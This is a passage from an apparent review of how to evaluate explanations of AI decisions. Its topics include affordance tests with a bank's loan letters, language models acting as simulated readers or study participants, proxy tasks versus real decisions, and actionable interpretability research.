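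One person's score means little with so short a list. Someone who picked five of the ten actions at random would get at least four right about 26% of the time. The bank should therefore compare averages across groups of readers, or look at how many readers miss each action. Norman repeats his partner Jakob Nielsen's advice that three to five people are enough for most design purposes. This is reasonable for finding serious omissions. If half of all readers overlook the sentence about the data, at least one of five will overlook it 97% of the time. But three to five readers are far too few to determine which of two decent letters is better.

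### The list can create the answers

If the researcher shows Evan the list and asks him to tick what he could do, he may tick "see the data" because he has just read it there. She should ask an open question first and show the list afterwards. The open answers indicate what came to mind, and the ticks indicate what he accepts as possible once he has thought of it.

Open answers are harder to score, though. Evan may name an action that isn't on the researcher's list of ten, and she then has to find out whether it is possible. If he says he could "talk to someone at the bank", she has to decide whether he means a review. Evan didn't mention closing a credit card, but he may never have considered it, so counting this as a "correct rejection" gives him too much credit. The false-alarm rate also depends on how many impossible actions the researcher lists. If she added six absurd ones, such as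 getting the loan by changing his name, the rate would fall from 25% to 10% without any change in his answers. For open answers, it is probably better to report the number of false alarms and the share of named actions that are possible, here 80%.

The catalogue of 60 actions compiled by Mansi and colleagues could supply candidates for a list, but not the answer key.

The timing of a test also matters, because one action can reveal another, which Gaver calls a sequential affordance. A person may have to grasp a door handle to discover that it turns. Evan may have to ask for his data before he discovers a wrong entry, which he can then have corrected. A researcher who questions him straight after he reads the letter will miss this second action.

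### Who decides what is possible?

The bank can check some actions by running its model on altered applications, and others by consulting its own rules. Whether Evan can take a second job depends on his life. Physical affordances show that researchers can sometimes measure such a relation. McGrenere and Ho describe the work of the psychologist William Warren, who divided the height of a stair, R, by the length of the climber's leg, L:

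π = R/L.

Warren found that climbing took the least energy at the same ratio for people of different heights, and that above another ratio nobody could climb the stairs on two legs. Gaver adds that people's judgments by eye matched the measurements very accurately. Warren could compare perception with what was possible because he had an independent standard for the latter.

For Evan, a similar ratio might be the hours he would have to work divided by the hours he has free. At $15 an hour, earning another $12,000 a year takes 800 hours, or 16 hours a week for 50 weeks. With 20 free hours a week his ratio is 0.8, and with 10 it is 1.6. But this ratio has no agreed limit, as the one for stairs does. A ratio of 0.95 might be bearable for a year or ruin his health in a month. McGrenere and Ho treat affordances as a matter of degree, from actions that are very hard to ones that are easy.

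The hit-and-miss test needs a cut-off, and the result can depend heavily on where the researcher puts it. If she decides that a second job is unrealistic for Evan, his hit rate becomes 3/5 and his false-alarm rate 2/5. His score drops from 42 points to 20, although his answers haven't changed. She could have a debt adviser and a loan officer judge the actions independently, and report separately on those they disagree about. She should also ask Evan about his free hours, family duties and savings before he reads the letter. If she asked him afterwards which actions were possible, he would be setting the standard used to score his own answers.

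Each applicant then needs a separate answer key. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) applies Jenny Davis's framework for examining for whom, and under what circumstances, a technology affords an action. A single parent with no childcare might have only four of Evan's six options. With a common key, she would be scored as missing an option when she correctly saw that a second job was out of reach, so people with the fewest options would appear to be the worst at reading the explanation. Volunteers who imagine being Evan may also answer based on their own circumstances unless the researcher tells them how much time and money he has.

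### "Could you?" and "would you?"

Even if a researcher has a good answer key, people may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Gibson thought that people perceive affordances directly. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (Liao and Holz, 2025) argues that people infer them from limited information and improve these inferences by trial and error. In this theory, a perceived affordance consists of an action, the person's confidence that it would succeed, and its predicted utility, or how good or bad they expect the outcome to be.

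Liao and Holz asked eight people to imagine a sturdy plank between two buildings, with $100 at the other end. With a safety net below, all eight said they could cross. Without the net, and with a drop of several hundred feet, five said they could not, and three said they could but would choose not to. Liao and Holz conclude that the danger lowered the predicted utility of crossing without lowering people's confidence in their ability. This conclusion seems premature, because the sample is very small and some of the five may have thought that fear would make them stumble. But the answers show that asking people whether they can do something is a poor way to separate ability from willingness.

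Evan's answers could be equally ambiguous. "I couldn't take a second job" may mean he has no time, or that he has the time and wants to spend it with his children. The test would count a miss in both cases, although in the second he has noticed the option and turned it down. For each action on the list, the researcher could instead ask him how likely it is to work if he tries it and how good or bad the result would be for him. If he gives the second job an 80% chance of getting him the loan and calls the result bad, she knows he has noticed the option.

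People's actions don't reliably show what they think will work, either. Liao and Holz asked the same eight people about a $1 lottery ticket with a $100 prize. None would buy it at odds of 1 in 1,000, but all of them would at 1 in 10, though five still expected to lose. Evan might likewise ask for a review that he expects to fail, because asking takes only a phone call.

If people learn affordances from experience, the same letter should also produce different scores for applicants with different histories. Someone whose last three requests for a review failed may not list a review as an option, even when the letter explicitly offers one. The researcher should therefore ask about earlier refusals, and avoid telling people which answers were right if she plans to test them again.

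## Can a language model take the place of the human reader?

A fair test of affordance needs an interviewer and a separate answer key for each applicant. Most tests with people are slow and costly for similar reasons, and there are far more explanations than participants. A bank that generates a letter for every refusal, for example, can't test each one on volunteers. Some researchers therefore give the explanation to a language model. The model may use it to predict the behaviour of the system being explained, as people do in a simulation test, or it may take a participant's place in a whole study, including the questionnaire.

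### Explaining and scoring neurons

The best-known early attempt, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. A neuron is a unit inside the model that produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. Almost nobody would ever read these explanations. OpenAI's announcement puts the number of neurons at 307,200, and a person who checked one explanation a minute, full-time, would need about two and a half years to check them all.

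The procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. **Score.** A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If a is the real activation and s the simulated one, the score is

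Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

In this invented example, one explanation of a neuron is "words about lending" and the other is "verbs".

| | The | bank | refused | my | loan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "words about lending" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "verbs" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

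Most of the real explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. A low score can have causes other than a badly written explanation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short explanation may not exist. The simulator may also have misused a good explanation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that simulators were still worse than people at the time. Today's models are much stronger, which should make simulators better at using explanations but shouldn't help with neurons that have no short explanation.

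GPT-4 might write explanations that another copy of GPT-4 could use but people could not. To check for this, Bills and colleagues asked people to compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. This is reassuring, but people can prefer an explanation without being able to predict anything from it.

### Detection and fuzzing

Single neurons are often hard to explain, so researchers turned to features, which are patterns of activity that a second network learns to separate out. A model can have millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces simulation, which predicts exact activations, with easier tests. In detection, a language model uses the explanation to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it checks whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that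 activate the feature. Fuzzing 100,000 features with an open model cost $676, while the most expensive form of simulation cost $18,700.

Detection also corrects a bias toward broad explanations by including passages that don't activate the feature. Researchers had usually scored simulations only on passages that do, so an explanation could be much too broad without losing points. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only when it means a lender, and the explanation is "the word 'bank'". If the test has five passages about lenders and five about riverbanks, a scorer that follows the explanation will mark all ten as active and get 50%, the same as guessing. If the researcher picks the five inactive passages at random, they probably won't contain the word, and the same explanation will get 100%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of inactive passages needs more work. *Building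 Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices of this general kind, about how to set up the pipeline, are the main source of variation in scores. Scores from different laboratories may therefore not be comparable.

### Models that explain their own answers

A language model can also explain its own answers in words. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested such explanations with counterfactual simulation. GPT-4 told them that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not. Chen and colleagues measure how often this goes wrong with

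precision = correct predictions / follow-up questions that the explanation lets the reader answer.

Suppose the bank used a language model to decide on loans, and its explanation to Evan was that nobody earning under $42,000 can afford the loan he wants. A reader is then asked to predict the model's decisions on applicants who earn $30,000, $38,000, $41,000 and $45,000, and on one whose income is unknown. The explanation doesn't cover the applicant with unknown income, so that question isn't counted. If the model approves the applicant who earns $41,000 but the reader's other three predictions are correct, the explanation's precision is 3/4, or 75%.

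This rule favours narrow explanations. Hase and Bansal avoided this bias by making people answer every question, while Chen and colleagues report a separate score for how varied the answerable questions are. For factual yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% with human readers. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.02).

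Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace those readers by comparing its predictions with the readers' own. On the factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (κ = 0.49 and 0.50). On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, GPT-4 again matched the level of agreement between people (κ = 0.30 and 0.27), but only because people agreed so little with each other.

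Precision also lacks a comparison with readers who saw no explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* includes one. GPT-5 mini predicted how smaller models, including Llama, would answer questions about a passage, with and without seeing their reasoning on a different question about the same passage. Llama's reasoning raised the share of Llama's answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly by 24.0 percentage points, but it also raised the share for other models by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of the gain probably came from clues about the passage, which would help anyone find the right answer, and only a quarter from information about Llama.

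### The same prediction test with people and machines

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gave a similar test to 28 people and two language models. They predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations. People had to answer every question, but the models could decline, and the researchers marked declined questions as wrong. The last row of the table is an estimate from the published figures that removes this difference by assuming the model would have guessed half of the declined questions correctly. Both GPT-4.1 rows cover only GPT-4's step-by-step explanations.

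| Reader | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 63% | 2 points |
| GPT-4.1, as published | 54% | 70% | 16 points |
| GPT-4.1, if it had guessed | 72% | 79% | 7 points |

More than half of GPT-4.1's gain came from declining fewer questions. The remaining 7 points may not differ from the gain among people, which has a margin of error of about 5 points. The published averages therefore don't show that the explanations helped machines eight times as much as people.

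However, people and machines often made different predictions, even when their averages were similar. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on only about 57% of the questions they shared, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker predictor, agreed with people slightly more often, on about 60%.

The explanations also raised people's average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale but hardly improved their accuracy. Testing only the models' accuracy would not have shown that the explanations might make people overconfident.

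### Models as study participants

A language model that replaces human participants has to reproduce their judgments as well as their predictions. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a study in which people rated how helpful two kinds of explanation were, predicted an AI's outputs and stated their confidence. The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. All seven did best on the predictions and worst on confidence.

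Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran the largest comparison, with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. They used rank correlation to check whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| What the explanations were for | What the study measured | Average rank correlation |
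|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film | Stated intention to see it | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to judge blood alcohol levels | Accuracy on new cases | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide when to rely on an AI | Accuracy of their decisions | 0.67 |
| Helping health workers improve a model | Accuracy of the retrained model | 0.57 |
| Advising refused loan applicants | Willingness to follow the advice | 0.51 |

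The average correlation over all five studies is 0.65, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, so a model that ordered them at random would have a 50% chance of a positive correlation and a one in six chance of a perfect one. The order found in the human studies is also uncertain. In the teaching study, people's accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither, so a repeat with new participants might well produce a different order. Still, the agreement isn't just luck, because all 14 models had positive correlations in three of the five studies and 13 did in the teaching study.

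The loan study is the closest to Evan's case, but it measured something different from the others. Kenny and colleagues didn't have the original materials, so they wrote 200 new plans for getting a refused loan approved and asked the models how willing they would be to carry them out. The models were less willing when a plan required larger changes, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. But the original study found only a moderate relationship between the size of the changes and people's willingness, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 may be less like a person than one with 0.50. If a model's ratings mostly reflect the size of the changes, the bank could calculate that size directly, without a simulated applicant.

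Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can order explanations correctly even if its ratings are wrong. Suppose people rate the directive at 5.0 and the counterfactual at 4.6. If a model rates both 0.9 too high, the order stays the same. If it rates the directive 0.2 too high and the counterfactual 0.9 too high, it gives them 5.2 and 5.5 and reverses the order. The order is safe as long as

difference between the model's two errors < difference between people's two ratings.

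Simulated participants are therefore most reliable when explanations differ a lot, which is when a small study with people would also detect the difference. When two drafts of a letter are nearly equal, the bank would need many participants and would be most tempted to simulate them, but the model is also most likely to rank the drafts wrongly. Taking more samples from the model doesn't help. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 samples were usually enough to recover the order a model would give with more, but this order can still differ from people's.

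Studies of ratings alone have mixed results. In *Explainable Recommendation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2025), a language model's ratings agreed with people's ratings about as well as people agreed with each other. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and models agreed on the rank of only one condition, the baseline, although the differences among the top four were small. People and models both rated longer explanations higher (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51, respectively). Length may therefore account for some of their agreement.

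Other research on simulated participants also gives reason for caution. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilt published experiments for language models and found that the models fell short of human-like behaviour. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that models' and people's answers diverged when a small change in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. It recommends checking models against people for every new use. Using a model would save the bank little if it had to do this for each new letter.

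A more modest use of a language model is to try out the questionnaire. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines the reasoning of simulated participants for signs that groups would interpret a question differently. This might have revealed the confusion between "could you" and "would you" in the affordance test. The researcher can judge for herself whether a question is ambiguous, so the simulation is useful even if its answers differ from people's.

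### A score for one kind of reader

All these scores depend on who is reading. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly but are almost useless to people. If the bank sent Evan thousands of coefficients from its credit model, a language model with a calculator could use them to predict every decision, but Evan would learn nothing from them.

A machine can also get less from an explanation than a person would, because it may do well without one. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. The gain was smaller for GPT-4.1 largely because it predicted better without explanations. If the bank switched to a stronger model, its letters' scores could fall even if the letters stayed the same. A machine can also have more trouble with the material than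 a person would. In the study of health workers, Kenny and colleagues found that some models misread the information they received or made poor use of feedback.

Researchers may also remove the difficulty they want to measure when they convert an explanation into text for a model. Kenny and colleagues gave the models feature attributions as text and numbers. Such a test would not detect a confusing bar chart, even if the chart were the main reason people fail to understand the explanation.

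A machine reader's score is therefore best treated as a measure of how informative an explanation is to that reader. It measures understandability for people only as far as they can use the same information.

### Screening explanations before people read them

Many researchers accept this and want to use the scores only to decide which explanations to test with people. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as a large-scale approximation that can justify later studies with people, and Kenny and colleagues suggest piloting the best-scoring methods with people.

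Low scores are arguably more trustworthy than high ones, because a placebic letter helps nobody predict the model, however clever they are. People may still like such a letter, as the pension experiment showed, so a prediction test with a machine could catch a fault that ratings miss. But a low gain is informative only if the machine had room to improve. If it already predicts 95% of decisions without the letter, even an excellent letter will appear useless.

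The best evidence for screening comes from Paulo and colleagues, who had people rate how well 81 explanations described the passages that activated a feature. These ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection and 0.32 with a score that takes less compute and is based on the similarity between the explanation and the passages. For each correlation, the table gives the estimated share of discarded explanations that would belong to the half people rate highest, assuming that scores and ratings both follow a bell curve.

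| Screen | Discard the lowest half | Discard the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Similarity | 39% | 27% |
| Fuzzing | 25% | 5% |

Fuzzing would work well for removing the worst tenth of explanations, but using it to remove half would throw away many good ones. These figures give little support to Paulo and colleagues' suggestion that the similarity score can broadly separate bad explanations from good ones. Screening can also discard a feature that people could understand in another way. One feature had an easily understood effect, making a model produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activated it had no simple pattern.

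The people in this study judged whether an explanation fitted a passage but didn't have to predict anything from it, so the correlations don't show that fuzzing identifies explanations people can use. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing use when they made a model justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% for normal explanations to 38% for these. This shows that the test can detect very bad explanations, but they used human readers for that set of questions, so it doesn't show that a language model can take the test in people's place.

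The bank could check its screen by giving volunteers a random sample of the letters the machine rejected, along with some it passed. If people predict the credit model equally well from both groups, the screen isn't helping.

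## Do results from simplified tasks hold in real use?

Volunteers reading the bank's letters in a study know that the letters are what matters, but a loan officer with 40 applications to get through may barely glance at the explanation beside each one. A prediction test could therefore favour an explanation that makes no difference at work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested for this problem in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* by using nearly the same explanations in a proxy task and a decision task.

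### Judging the fat on a plate

Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and it was wrong about six meals. Its inductive explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and left participants to work out what this implied. Its deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest.

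In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendations and 18 had no AI. Bold marks the significantly better result in each pair.

| Task and measure | Inductive | Deductive |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: trust in the AI (1–5) | **3.55** | 3.40 |
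| Proxy: share of people who preferred it | **62%** | 38% |
| Proxy: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | **3.68** |
| Decision: share of people who preferred it | 37% | **63%** |
| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | **63%** | 48% |

People preferred the photographs when they had to predict the AI's decision, but they preferred the ingredient lists when they had to decide for themselves. A reversal this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the decision task, people also preferred and trusted the kind of explanation that made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

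The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, though. Over all 24 meals, the two kinds of explanation led to about equally accurate decisions, and the proxy task also found no difference in accuracy. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the proxy task worked. But the proxy task could hardly have shown how people would respond to the AI's mistakes, because people who already know the true fat content can't be misled about it.

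Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People in the proxy task had to study the explanations, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding than the photographs. People in the decision task could go along with the AI without studying the explanations. In a third study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, like the people in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants pay more attention. But the participants were mostly graduate students who took part in person, which might also explain why their preferences differed from those in the earlier decision task.

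The decision task was a simplification too, since participants were online workers and nobody had to eat the meals.

### Later results

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results. Newer studies have mostly tested whether ratings predict performance, with mixed results. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactuals improved task performance but received the lowest satisfaction ratings, 3.41 when the AI was more accurate and 3.19 when it was less accurate. Rules received the highest, 3.80 and 3.61. In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, as in the pension experiment, informative explanations led to better performance than placebic ones but not to significantly higher ratings.

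*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) is partly a counterexample. People both preferred explanations in words and performed better with them than with feature-importance maps. But they made the fewest consecutive mistakes with decision trees, which they liked least. Preference can therefore agree with performance, but measuring preference alone doesn't show whether it does.

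There is less new evidence about proxy tasks. Baer and colleagues grant that success in forward simulation may not carry over to decisions, but they call it a minimal requirement. They argue that an explanation that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them decide in practice. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues doubt that the ability to predict a model is either necessary or sufficient, since people rarely have to predict one at work.

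### Three fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran what Doshi-Velez and Kim call an application-grounded study. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed past purchases from a large online retailer, 500 in each condition. The same analysts had taken part in an earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, who concluded that explanations made the analysts' decisions more accurate. That earlier study used equal numbers of honest and fraudulent purchases, let the analysts only accept or reject them, and counted every mistake equally.

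The new study used the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and measured lost revenue. The researchers estimated that accepting a fraudulent purchase cost the retailer three times the purchase's value and that rejecting an honest one cost 0.8 times its value.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Sure of their decision |
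|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 | 12% |
| Details and the model's fraud score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 | 24% |
| The same with TreeSHAP attributions | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 | 27% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter attributions | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 | 33% |
| The same with LIME attributions | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 | 36% |
| The same with randomly chosen features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 | Similar to score alone |

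No explanation method significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, compared with the score alone. Taken together, the three methods made the analysts significantly slower (p = 0.03). LIME and TreeInterpreter made the analysts sure of their decisions significantly more often, so researchers who had asked only about confidence would have recommended those two methods.

The LIME condition had the highest accuracy and the highest losses. This may be chance, because each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases, but it shows how much the result depends on whether one measures accuracy or losses. An analyst who accepted every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. By the study's cost estimates, and if all purchases had the same value, that analyst would also have lost the retailer about 13% of its possible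 revenue, more than the real analysts lost in any condition.

The study had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have hidden or exaggerated an effect. The researchers also changed several features of the earlier study at once, so it is hard to tell which change altered the conclusion. Still, the analysts were doing something close to their normal work, and a large benefit from these explanations would probably have been visible.

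### Why better decisions are an imperfect indicator

It might seem that the bank should simply measure whether its loan officers decide better with explanations. But their decisions also depend on the model, on what the officers already know and on how readily they follow its advice. If the model is right in a share m of cases, people's overall accuracy is

accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × b,

where a is how often they are right when the model is right, and b is how often they are right when it is wrong. With the figures for the meals, the inductive explanations give

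0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 ≈ 74%,

and the deductive ones give 73%. Now suppose that a and b stay the same but the AI is right only 60% of the time. The inductive explanations then win by 72% to 68%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the deductive ones win by 79% to 77%. People would probably adjust to a better or worse AI, and the gap between 78% and 81% was not significant, so these are not forecasts. But a study that reports only overall accuracy may be telling us as much about the model as about the explanations.

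An explanation can also improve decisions just by persuading people to agree with an AI that is better than they are. People without an AI judged 46% of the meals correctly, roughly what they would get by guessing. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time, slightly more often than the people who had explanations to read. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes this as a tension in the research, since explanations may improve performance in some settings while encouraging uncritical agreement. The bank should report a and b separately, because an explanation that only makes officers agree with the AI more often will usually raise a and lower b.

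To account for expertise, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose working out how much people could gain before testing any explanation. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who draws every useful conclusion from the information available. The possible gain is

best score from the case information − best score from people's unaided decisions.

Suppose an ideal decision-maker could correctly predict repayment for 80% of applicants from their applications. If she saw only the decisions of new loan officers, she could predict it for 65%, and if she saw only those of experienced officers, 78%. New officers could therefore improve by 15 points and experienced officers by only 2, so the same explanation could appear to help a lot in a study of new officers and hardly at all in a study of experienced ones. If the officers also know things that are not in the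 application, the highest possible accuracy is above 80%, and Guo and colleagues adjust for this.

They also prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation if she already has the model's input and output, because the explanation is computed from these. So an explanation can help only people who don't make full use of the information they have.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps of the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, examples of similar reviews raised it by 8, and heatmaps that marked words at random raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. The random marks contained no information about the AI's reasons, so perhaps they helped by making people read more closely. They also count against Baer and colleagues' minimal requirement, since they improved decisions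 but could hardly have helped anyone predict the AI. In a second study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations added little information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks with a fixed set of options. Among 7,706 participants who had an AI's advice either with or without explanations, the explanations improved performance only slightly on average. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average may be smaller. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effect. The choice between them may still matter to the bank, because an average over many tasks can hide a type that helps with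 one task and hinders with another.

### Which criteria matter for which use?

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience how important 12 criteria are when someone uses an explanation for a particular purpose. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as assessing loans or diagnosing patients, while the workers all considered an AI that gives investment advice.

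When ratings for all purposes were combined, correctness had the highest average importance, at 4.31 out of 5. Next came openness about the explanation's own limitations (4.27) and about the AI's uncertainty (4.20). Understandability was sixth (3.96), actionability eighth (3.72) and novelty last (2.93). The order changed with the purpose.

| Purpose | Correctness | Understandability | Completeness | Actionability |
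|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing what the AI can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.45 | 3.78 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.34 | 3.97 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.31 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Learning about a subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 4.04 | 3.55 |
| Auditing the AI | 4.66 | 3.60 | 4.28 | 3.34 |

Only the experts rated a sixth purpose, improving the model. For this purpose, they ranked correctness first and stability second. Stability means that similar cases should get similar explanations.

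If these priorities are right, no single score can rank explanations for every purpose. Liao and colleagues suggest multiplying an explanation's score on each criterion by the importance of that criterion for the intended use, then adding up the results. Suppose the bank has a short counterfactual that scores 5 for understandability and 2 for completeness, and a full scoring rule that scores 2 and 5. For making a decision, the totals are

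counterfactual: 5 × 4.07 + 2 × 3.34 = 27.0
scoring rule: 2 × 4.07 + 5 × 3.34 = 24.8.

For an audit, the scoring rule wins by 28.6 to 26.6. The bank would therefore need both explanations.

However, the weights are too similar to change the ranking often. If the counterfactual scored 3 for completeness, it would rank first for both purposes. Adding the scores also lets a high score for clarity offset a low score for correctness, which an auditor would not accept. The bank could instead set minimum scores for the most important criteria and compare only the explanations that meet them.

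The ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants show how much opinions can change once people have a decision to make. The evidence that experts' priorities depended on the purpose was moderate (p = 0.038). Their priorities didn't depend significantly on the application, but with about seven experts per application, the study could easily have missed a difference. The two groups also disagreed about some criteria, such as personalisation, which experts rated 3.14 on average and online workers rated 3.88.

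Liao and colleagues suggest that actionability ranked in the middle because more specific criteria describe what people need. Another reason may be that the survey's six purposes covered people who use, improve or check an AI, but not people like Evan, who want to change its decision about them. Refused applicants might well rank actionability near the top.

Simulated readers may help identify which properties matter for which task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports that these simulations accurately predicted people's preferences in three tasks. The bank would still have to check those preferences against decisions.

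### Judging research on model internals by what people do with it

Some explanations are not meant for applicants or loan officers. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work inside, often to make them safer or more reliable. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge this research by the actions it enables as well as by how well it explains models. They call research actionable if its insights into a model guide people towards a goal outside interpretability research, through decisions they would not otherwise have made. This is broader than actionability for someone like Evan, because the person who acts may be a developer, a doctor or a regulator.

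Orgad and colleagues rate each piece of work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action is useful. Suppose the bank's credit model is a neural network, and a researcher finds a part of it that responds to postcodes. If she writes that this "could inform work on fairness", her work scores low on both. If she specifies which weights to change, it scores high on concreteness. To score high on validation as well, she has to make the change and show, for example, that postcodes no longer affect refusals and that the model still predicts repayment as well as before.

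She should also compare her method with simpler ones, such as retraining the model without postcodes. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They cite the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

Figures from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability have been cited as evidence that researchers often neglect actions. At the workshop, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who criticised them for not being actionable enough. This share is hard to interpret. People who submit to such a workshop presumably try to be actionable, so the share could be higher elsewhere, but the workshop's reviewers were also more likely than most to raise the issue. The share also depends on how many reviewers each paper had. With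 three independent reviewers per paper, each would need to flag only about 8% of papers to produce it.

The main objection is that exploratory work can take a long time to become useful. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful actions. Orgad and colleagues give an example that supports him. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory that stores keys and values. They recommended no specific action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit what models had learned.

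Orgad and colleagues reply that they agree. They want the field to track actionability, but don't demand that every project produce an action straight away. This answers the objection as long as the scales only describe research. Once reviewers use them to decide what to publish, a paper like the one from 2021 could lose out to a less important one with a tested application. Useless work and early work can both score low, so it would make sense to score papers again after a few years. Even then, someone would have to judge whether developers would have found the same fix without the insight, and few developers keep records that could settle this.
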